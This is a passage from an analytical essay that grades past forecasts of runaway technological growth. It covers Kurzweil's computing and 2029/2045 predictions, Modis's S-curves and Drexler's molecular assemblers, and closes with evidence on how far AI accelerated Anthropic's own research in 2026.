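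The chip industry's record counts against this version, since chip makers kept adding researchers and the growth rate still did not rise.

Kurzweil's preferred equation does not need outside money. He argued that the value of a network with n members grows as n log n, and that knowledge benefits from a similar network effect:

dA/dt = A + A ln A

Once A is large, the second term dominates and the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to ln A. A technology that grows by 10% a year at level 100 will grow by about 20% at level 10,000 and 40% at level 100 million. This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Ord shows that dA/dt = A log A never reaches a singularity, because its doubling times shrink too slowly, roughly in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4.

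Kurzweil knew that dA/dt = A² would produce a mathematical singularity, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He still used the word "singularity" because he expected change to become too fast for unaided human brains to follow. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders cannot see past, although nothing is infinite there.

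Kurzweil was answering the writer Kevin Kelly, who had criticised the idea in an essay in his online book The Technium. Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but said its effects differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand people cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape on the chart, but it changed daily life. This is a fair answer, but it means the date of the singularity depends on how much change people can absorb, which the equation does not include.

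### Computing per dollar since 2001

Kurzweil's evidence for a rising growth rate was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. He fitted a double-exponential formula to the data. The right-hand column below gives the doubling times that the formula implies.

| Period | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
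| 1910–1950 | 3 years (his chart) | 2.8 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years (his chart) | 2.0 years |
| About 2000 | 1 year (his chart) | 1.2 years |
| 2006–2021 | 2.5 years (470 graphics processors) | 1.0 years |
| 2023–2025 | 1.7 years (AI chips) | 0.9 years |

The growth rate did not keep rising. The formula implied that performance per dollar would be growing by nearly 120% a year in 2025, but Epoch AI measured about 49% a year for AI chips between early 2023 and the end of 2025. For graphics processors, performance per dollar grew by about 33% a year from 2006 to 2021. That is roughly a 70-fold improvement, compared with the 27,000-fold improvement the formula implied. The two measurements cover different chips and weight them differently, so the higher recent figure is weak evidence of a new acceleration. Growth slowed after about 2000 and then stayed fairly close to an ordinary exponential.

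Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that standard measurements probably understate progress, because AI developers use less precise arithmetic that runs faster. On standard calculations, the RTX 5090 card that matched Moravec's figure for the brain's speed reached only the level the formula predicted for 2016. At the card's lowest precision, Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the level predicted for 2021. By that measure, computing was only about four years behind the formula when the card went on sale in January 2025. But the lowest-precision mode already uses four-bit numbers, so engineers have little precision left to give up.

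Kurzweil did better on supercomputers, which he expected to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010. They did in about 2012. He was also right that computing would keep getting cheaper after one approach ran out. When clock speeds stalled, chips with many processors working in parallel took over. But these were still silicon integrated circuits, and computing got cheaper no faster than before. The chain of S-curves he predicted was therefore only partly borne out, and the acceleration did not occur.

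### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail for others to grade. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. These two groups give his often-quoted accuracy rate of 86%. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. Earlier that year he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct.

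In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine took part, and one rated every statement. A separate group, organised through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to ignore the effects of the Covid pandemic. They were also to ignore how trivial or specific a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true.

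| Scoring | Judges | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, by Kurzweil | 1, himself | 86% | 2%, with 12% partially correct |
| 2009, by Armstrong's volunteers | 9 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, by the Youtopia group | Several | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, by Armstrong's volunteers | 34 | 24% | 65% |

A software engineer working alone graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and arrived at 7%. These graders used different lists and standards, so we can learn little about Kurzweil from the gap between 7% and 42%. The fall between 2009 and 2019 is more informative, because Armstrong used a similar method both times. Five of the 2019 statements got the lowest mark from everyone who rated them. Most were about virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

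Whether one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came true depends on how its wording is read. He wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. The prediction is false if "embedded" means built into the garment and "personal computer" means what most people meant by it in 1999.

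John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, found another problem with the broad reading. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If carrying a smartphone counts as computers disappearing, the prediction was already true when he made it, since some of his audience probably had smartphones in their pockets.

The engineer who counted 7% also objected that Kurzweil rounds growth up to fit his theory. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. According to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026), Kurzweil now expects science to pass the one-year threshold by 2032, 21 years later than he first predicted.

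Kurzweil's predictions about computing were more reliable than his others, and Albright had found the same of Kahn and Wiener's predictions. In his first book, published in 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Kurzweil also claimed that all of history was speeding up. He plotted milestones such as the first cells, the first tools, printing and the computer, and showed that the gaps between them had shrunk steadily. He thought that by 2001 the gaps were halving every ten years.

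Such a chart can result from the way people remember history. Suppose a historian lists the great events of the last ten years, the last hundred, the last thousand and so on, and finds about three worth naming in each period. The gaps between events will shrink about tenfold with each period toward the present and converge on the year of writing. A historian in 1900 would have got the same curve, ending in 1900. Henry Adams's phases, which he drew up in 1909, converged on 1921.

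The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a related objection in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*. He asked whether Kurzweil had picked the points that fitted his curve, and complained that the chart treated the Cambrian explosion and modern gadgets as the same kind of event. Kurzweil used many people's lists, which protects against one author's whims but not against a habit they all share.

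Kelly's essay included a version of the chart on which the blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because both axes were logarithmic, and he said forecasters can extend a trend only when calendar time is on a linear scale. The milestone charts were meant to show only that change had sped up. He was right about the extension, but his reply does not address how the milestones were selected, which could also produce the past acceleration on the charts.

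### Modis's rival curve

The physicist Theodore Modis used the same kind of data to predict a slowdown. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he grouped 302 events from 13 lists into 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time.

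He then fitted two curves to these values, using the milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. An S-curve fitted somewhat better than an exponential, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and it put the fastest change at around 1990. The two curves gave very different dates for the milestones after 1995:

| Curve | Next milestones |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2008, 2015, 2018, then ever closer together |
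| S-curve | 2033, 2078, then ever further apart |

In Modis's exponential, each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2020. This is a finite-time singularity, which is more extreme than exponential growth and does not occur in Kurzweil's own equation. Kurzweil's rule that gaps halve every ten years gives slower acceleration, but if it started from the same 13-year gap, it would still have produced four milestones by the end of 2023.

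In an update to his paper, Modis reported that none of the three milestones the exponential curve had predicted by 2018 had appeared. Modis (2022) concluded that the S-curve's dates still held. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023, and expects the next around 2050. AI therefore came 28 years after the 1995 milestone, whereas the S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 13.

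This favours the S-curve, but Modis decides which events count as milestones. Someone looking for three by 2018 could pick the smartphone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The 2002 data had the same weakness, because the recent milestones, which mattered most for choosing between the curves, came from Modis's own list. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its dates for that period were too coarse to use.

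In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also responded to the idea of an endless chain of S-curves, arguing that the small curves together form a larger S-curve that levels off too. Kurzweil accepts that computing has physical limits, but expects it to reach them only late this century. They therefore disagree about when the ceiling comes, which is hard to tell from early data because an S-curve at 13% of its ceiling differs from the matching exponential by only about 15%.

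Modis's results show how unreliable such ceilings can be. He fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, while the data since 1950 give a ceiling not far above 9 billion. He also forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population within ten years, but it later passed half.

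### 2029 and 2045

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 (Orf, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, 2026). He still stands by that date and by his prediction of a singularity in 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

As of December 2026, three years remain before the first date passes, and the best people still outdo AI systems at some open-ended work. But the date looks far more plausible than it did in 2010, when Rennie reported experts' objections that people had at most a faint idea of how to build such a machine.

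The clearest test of the 2029 date is a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under its rules, three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with a machine and with three people. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also seem at least as human as two of the people. A machine could pass and still be unable to do many human jobs, so a win for Kurzweil would confirm his prediction only for conversation. To confirm it for human-level AI in general, one system, or several working together, would have to do the intellectual work of skilled people across nearly all fields by the end of 2029.

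Even then, Kurzweil would be only partly right about the mechanism. In 2006 he expected scientists to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and engineers to build AI from them. That time has passed, and neuroscientists have mapped every connection in a fruit fly's brain but nothing close to that in a human one. Developers have built today's AI mostly without knowing the brain's operating principles. His plan also relied on tiny robots that would scan the brain from inside, but nanotechnology is well behind his forecast.

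Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with AI and become a million times more intelligent by 2045 is harder to grade, because nobody has a unit for measuring such a gain. His computing forecast is easier to check. The appendix to his 2005 book forecasts that $1,000 will buy the processing power of all human brains, 10²⁶ calculations a second, in about 2049. If computing grew by 49% a year from the RTX 5090's low-precision speed, it would reach that level in about 2085. For his predictions to come true in the 2040s, the growth rate would have to start rising again soon. A fair grader would also want to see most people using AI as part of their own thinking, rather than through a screen.

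## Drexler's assemblers: machines that build copies of themselves

Kurzweil's brain-scanning robots depended on an older forecast, made by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler described machines smaller than a living cell, called assemblers, that would build things by moving molecules into place under program control. He wrote that they would be able to bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern". An assembler could also build another assembler, whereas the automatic factories of the 1950s needed engineers to build their successors. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare society for the technology, repeats his definition in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*.

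### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler expected people to reach assemblers through a series of tools:

1. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and use them as the parts of simple molecular machines.
2. These protein machines help build a second generation of machines from tougher materials.
3. Better tools build still better tools until one of them is an assembler, which can make copies of itself.
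4. Engineers have meanwhile worked out designs on computers for products that nobody can yet make, and assemblers build them at once.

In this feedback loop, preparing designs in advance would remove the usual delay between a new manufacturing method and the products that use it.

Drexler also expected short generation times. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a 1991 book he wrote with two colleagues, contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take decades, with software, where it takes minutes or hours. The chapter predicts that experiments with the first molecular manipulators will be reasonably fast, because a single chemical step can take seconds.

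### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage in which Drexler calculated how fast assemblers could multiply. His replicator has several robot arms, a reader for a molecular tape that holds the instructions, and a simple computer. He estimated that it would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The population would double 36 times in ten hours, so one replicator would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

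If the replicators were made of carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh just over a milligram. But if supplies lasted, the population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

Without copying, molecular machines could not make anything large. In an example from a talk on the website Fourmilab, one arm placing a million atoms a second would need about three billion years to build a vacuum tube, which contains about 10²³ atoms. Freitas and Merkle also see a commercial reason for fast copying, because a factory that took 2 to 20 years to grow from a seed machine might be obsolete before it made anything. Replicators that copied themselves in around 1,000 seconds could expand a factory a millionfold within days.

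Drexler's arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on several conditions:

- Someone has to supply the materials. Drexler imagined the replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and wrote that it would need materials, energy and instructions. Popular accounts were less careful. The home-computing magazine Compute! (1987) told its readers that replicators would copy themselves "using air or mud".
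- Energy has to get in and heat has to get out. Suppose placing each atom releases one electronvolt of heat, roughly a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. A tonne of replicators would then give off about eight megawatts, and making each kilogram would release enough heat to boil away three kilograms of water.
- Nearly every placement has to succeed. If one placement in a billion goes wrong, and any error ruins the copy, only 37% of copies work. Ten hours then yield about 80,000 working replicators instead of 69 billion.
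- The arms have to keep up with the fastest enzymes. Drexler pointed out that some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, but an enzyme repeats one reaction, while an assembler would have to keep changing its tools and position.

Even under these conditions, the population would only grow exponentially, because each copy is no better than the original. Progress would run away only if assemblers also led to faster assemblers. Drexler expected AI engineers running on assembler-built computers to speed up the design work, but he did not include this in his replication calculation.

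### Dates that have passed

Drexler's supporters were reluctant at first to say when assemblers would arrive. The Foresight Institute, looking back in 2018, found that his clearest early statement dated from 1994, when he said that people hoping for the benefits should plan on 20 years and people worried that a competitor would get there first should plan on 10. Both figures were meant to be "conservative", so his own best guess presumably lay between 2004 and 2014.

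A year earlier he had made a related forecast about electronics, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions. He wrote that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, and that a million supercomputers of the time could then fit in a pocket. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 filled a large hall and was still less than a million times as fast as the fastest of 1993.

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would appear:

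| Researcher | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 2000 |
| Robert Birge, chemist | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 2010 |
| K. Eric Drexler | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 2025 |

All five dates have passed without an assembler. Drexler's date was later than three of the other four. Smalley gave the earliest date. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 as a co-discoverer of fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, and later became the best-known opponent of assemblers. He may have had something simpler than Drexler's design in mind in 1995, so his date is weak evidence that he once accepted that design.

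Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025 has failed too. By 2018 the Foresight Institute saw no sign that anyone was close to perfecting such a device, and asked whether it would always seem about 20 years away.

### Fingers, water and a very short list

Smalley set out his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001, and Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed.

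Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and move it into place, and the molecule's atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without further help. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, also work without fingers. Smalley insisted that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but Drexler's argument was stronger, since cells show that precise chemistry doesn't require fingers.

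Smalley then asked where an assembler would get its enzymes. He wrote that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon crystals or anything else that living things cannot make. Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* replied that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that some work on vapours. Smalley was therefore wrong that enzymes need water. But an enzyme that works in a dry solvent is far from being able to build a computer, and Drexler planned to use no enzymes in the finished system.

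Drexler and Smalley disagreed most about how far mechanical positioning can control a reaction. Drexler thought it would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. He expected well-chosen ingredients to allow a million reliable steps a second. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the desired one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

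Neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle this in 2003. Drexler relied on theory and computer simulations, including one in which Merkle and a colleague modeled a tool that adds a carbon atom to a diamond surface. Smalley had no proof that the list was short, and supported his view partly by comparing chemistry to love. He also asked how an assembler would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler offered a reasonable principle but no design, answering that factories already handle such problems with computer control and spare components.

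Smalley and Drexler also argued about public fear. Some readers of *Engines of Creation* worried that escaped replicators would consume the living world, a scenario called "grey goo". Baum reports that Smalley thought such speculation threatened support for nanotechnology research. Drexler thought denying the possibility would leave people unprepared for real dangers, and called for an independent scientific review.

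### The 2006 review

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to judge whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules in a liquid join by themselves as they bump into each other. The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, then went further and considered Drexler's proposals.

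The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) is neither an endorsement nor a refutation. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science and that engineers could calculate a proposed machine's performance. But it found that nobody could reliably predict four things:

- the range of reactions such machines could carry out
- their error rates
- their speed
- their energy efficiency

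The committee explained that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. Making Drexler's machines might be easy with the right tools, but those tools did not exist, and his arguments did not amount to a research plan. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but the first satellite was launched 54 years later.

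In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) welcomed the review as the first informed judgement of his ideas in 20 years. That was fair, but he had told Smalley that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", and the committee thought the analysis's most important numbers were still uncertain.

### Factories instead of replicators

By then Drexler no longer wanted to build free-living replicators. In the same 2006 letter he wrote that his early approach would have been "needlessly complex and inefficient", and that there was no need for tiny self-replicating machines. He had already described an alternative in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), a desktop "nanofactory" in which molecular machines fixed in place would make small parts and larger machines would join them into finished products. His ally Merkle was still defending self-replicating assemblers as the most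 likely route in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999).

A nanofactory would be much safer than a free-living replicator, since it could not gather its own raw materials. But the feedback loop remained, because a nanofactory could make more nanofactories. Drexler expected a 10-kilogram factory to produce 10 kilograms of goods in hours or less. If each factory copied itself every ten hours, one would become about a thousand in just over four days. People would have to supply the chemicals and choose to make factories instead of other goods, but growth would still be far faster than in any existing industry.

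### Eighteen carbon atoms in an X

The work closest to Drexler's original idea now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and the company is testing the kind of reaction they had studied on computers for decades.

Its researchers use an unusual form of scanning tunnelling microscope. The standard instrument moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. In CBN's version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and a flat piece of silicon above them is the building site. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place one pair:

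1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving two reactive spots.
2. They use a higher voltage to strip the iodine from a molecule, away from the building site.
3. They line up the molecule with the spots and switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical force drives the reaction.
4. They push the two surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking a new image after each attempt, until the carbon pair has moved across.

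This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to pairs already in place, making four-atom chains. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of placing all eight atoms correctly, and the replicator in Drexler's calculation has a billion atoms.

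The same group's results help settle the argument about control. On silicon without the hydrogen layer, the same kind of molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned molecule, with carbon in place of a germanium atom and shorter legs, that removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction. But chemists can correct this by changing the molecule or its surroundings, as Drexler argued, though they still have only a few reliable reactions.

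Cowie and colleagues also found that calculations poorly predicted one important step, which supports the National Research Council's view that experiments were needed. When the surfaces separate, the carbon stays on the silicon only if its bond to the germanium breaks first. Calculations on simplified models put the two bonds at almost the same strength, with the germanium bond slightly stronger, but in the experiments the germanium bond usually broke.

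These experiments took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 degrees above it. The longest sequence Blue and colleagues report removed about ten silicon atoms. Chemists made the molecular tools beforehand by ordinary methods, and the researchers used a fresh molecule for each new carbon pair. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* stresses that the experiments do not amount to an assembler. The apparatus cannot make its own tools, so the feedback loop has not started.

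AI may reduce the human guidance such work needs. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can move individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). But moving molecules does not solve the problem of making the tools.

### Scoring the steps

| Step in Drexler's loop | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
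|---|---|---|
| Biochemists design proteins that fold into chosen shapes | Routine for many shapes, with the help of AI | Hit |
| Protein machines build tougher, more capable machines | Designed proteins serve mainly as drugs, sensors and catalysts | Miss so far |
| A programmable assembler builds almost any stable structure | Researchers can place or remove a few atoms on silicon | Miss so far |
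| Assemblers copy themselves | No artificial machine does this from simple chemicals | Miss so far |
| Assemblers build designs prepared in advance | Designs exist, but no assembler | Untested |

Drexler was impressively right about proteins. Almost nobody could design a new protein in 1986, and by 2006 he reported that it took weeks. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and biochemists now use related AI systems to design new ones. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) counts this among the foundations that are no longer hypothetical, but still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

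Researchers can fold long strands of DNA into almost any small shape, a method called DNA origami. In 2006 Drexler hoped to use such shapes as frames for holding protein machines. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, describes uses in sensing, drug delivery and electronics, with stability and large-scale manufacture still unsolved. Here too, researchers found uses for the early tools but did not use them to build the next generation of tools.

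Designing molecular machinery proved easier than working out how to build it. Drexler published detailed plans for such machinery in 1992, but the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that hoped to build a nanofactory out of diamond-like materials, says the first comprehensive description of a possible way to build one came in 2025, 33 years later.

### Why assemblers did not arrive

One explanation is that a general assembler is physically impossible, which remains an open question. Bacteria are full of molecular machines and can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so some self-copying molecular machinery is possible. CBN's new experiments make the narrow idea more plausible by showing that mechanical force can build structures that cells do not make. But bacteria use a limited set of materials and reactions, and nobody has shown that a machine could build "virtually any stable pattern"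 quickly and with few errors. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might come.

Drexler blames a lack of support. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and spent billions of dollars on it, mostly on research into materials, coatings and electronics. The Foresight Nanotech Institute complained in the 2000s that none of this money had gone directly to molecular manufacturing. The New Atlantis reported that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's vision in mind and thought they were investing in it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, still finds relatively little investment in the field.

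The institute was campaigning for this money, but its basic complaint seems accurate. It also fits the recent progress, which came after the Canadian government and CBN's parent company, a banknote printer, paid for a dedicated team. However, the initiative began 14 years after *Engines of Creation*, so its choices can't explain the earlier lack of progress. Drexler also told a conference in 1998 that he had never been refused a federal grant because he had never applied for one. Some chemists also had scientific reasons for staying away. George Whitesides of Harvard told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as researchers learned more about building at this scale.

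The lack of useful products on the way to an assembler explains more, because it also explains the shortage of private money. A machine that can place 18 atoms makes nothing to sell, unlike a chip factory, and neither would one that could place 18,000 if it worked slowly and near absolute zero. Zyvex, a company founded in 1997 to build Drexler's assembler, ended up selling laboratory instruments and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes. Protein design and DNA origami were useful, but mostly in medicine and research, so the people who improved them had little reason to turn them into machine tools.

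Drexler knew that the path to molecular manufacturing needed useful steps, and in 2006 he thought protein and DNA engineering had opened one that led there "step by useful step". He did not show that each step would pay for the next. His replication calculation begins with a finished assembler, after which growth would be cheap and fast. Until then, people have to pay for every improvement and make every tool, as they still do forty years after his calculation.

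## Whether AI now does the research step that earlier technologies left to people

People still make every tool on the way to Drexler's assembler, and most of the earlier loops also had a step that the technology did not perform. For each forecast, the table lists what was supposed to feed back, how long one cycle takes, and the missing step.

| Forecast | What was supposed to feed back | Generation time | Missing step |
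|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1904–1909 | Captured natural forces attract more minds, which capture more forces | Not stated, but societies need years to train a researcher | Research |
| Fuller and the knowledge-doubling curve | Knowledge leads to more knowledge | Not stated | Research (the curve names no mechanism) |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | More people develop better technology, which supports more people | About 20 years, for a child to grow up | Births, because richer parents chose smaller families |
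| Automatic factories, 1946–1966 | Automation pays for more automation and, in the strong version, designs it | Years, to design and build a plant | Design, set-up and maintenance |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | No loop, only a trend of faster change | None | Choosing what to calculate and judging the results |
| Good, 1959–1970 | Machines design better machines | Not stated | Machine design |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still | Zero in his equations, years in real chip factories | Research |
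| Moravec, 1976–1998 | Machines with brain-sized computers engineer better machines | Not stated | Software that can do engineering |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman minds create still smarter minds | Not stated, but ever shorter | A superhuman mind to start the loop |
| Kurzweil, 2001–2005 | Better computers add to the knowledge of how to build computers | Zero in his equations, years in real chip factories | Research |
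| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers build more assemblers and better tools | 1,000 seconds per copy, once one exists | The first assembler, and the tools to make it |

Apart from the population loop, nearly all of these loops depended on people for research or design, so they could run only as fast as people did that work. AI is the first technology in the table that does a large part of it. Building a better AI model takes ideas, code, experiments, a training run, an evaluation and chips. By late 2026, AI did most of the coding and a good deal of the experimental work, but much less of the rest.

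### From ideas to chips

People still chose most of the research directions. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its engineering much more than its research judgement, according to Kwa (2026). Kwa is a researcher at METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models and that studied Anthropic that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". AI systems had proved major open theorems by then, so they were capable of original ideas. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof, while testing a new training method may take weeks of experiments.

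By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main repository, according to BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*. Claude also succeeded at 76% of open-ended engineering tasks.

AI agents also ran experiments, fixed bugs in them and suggested what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing results is easier than choosing an experiment, because somebody has already decided that the question is worth asking and shown that the method works.

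AI improves the software used to train models, but training a leading model still takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, made one important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by only 1%.

AI also helps with evaluation. METR used Anthropic's models to analyze data in its study of the company. But people decide which abilities to measure and whether a test is still informative. These decisions have become harder as models approach perfect scores on older benchmarks.

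AI contributes least to the supply of chips. It helps engineers lay out circuits, and AlphaEvolve proposed a way to simplify a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. But companies still have to build the factories and install the machines, and each advanced chip takes months to make.

### Two years of progress in one

The closest outside study of the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

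METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

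The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

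METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's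 were very uncertain about it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. He focuses on the computing power that researchers use for experiments, rather than the power used to train the final model. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

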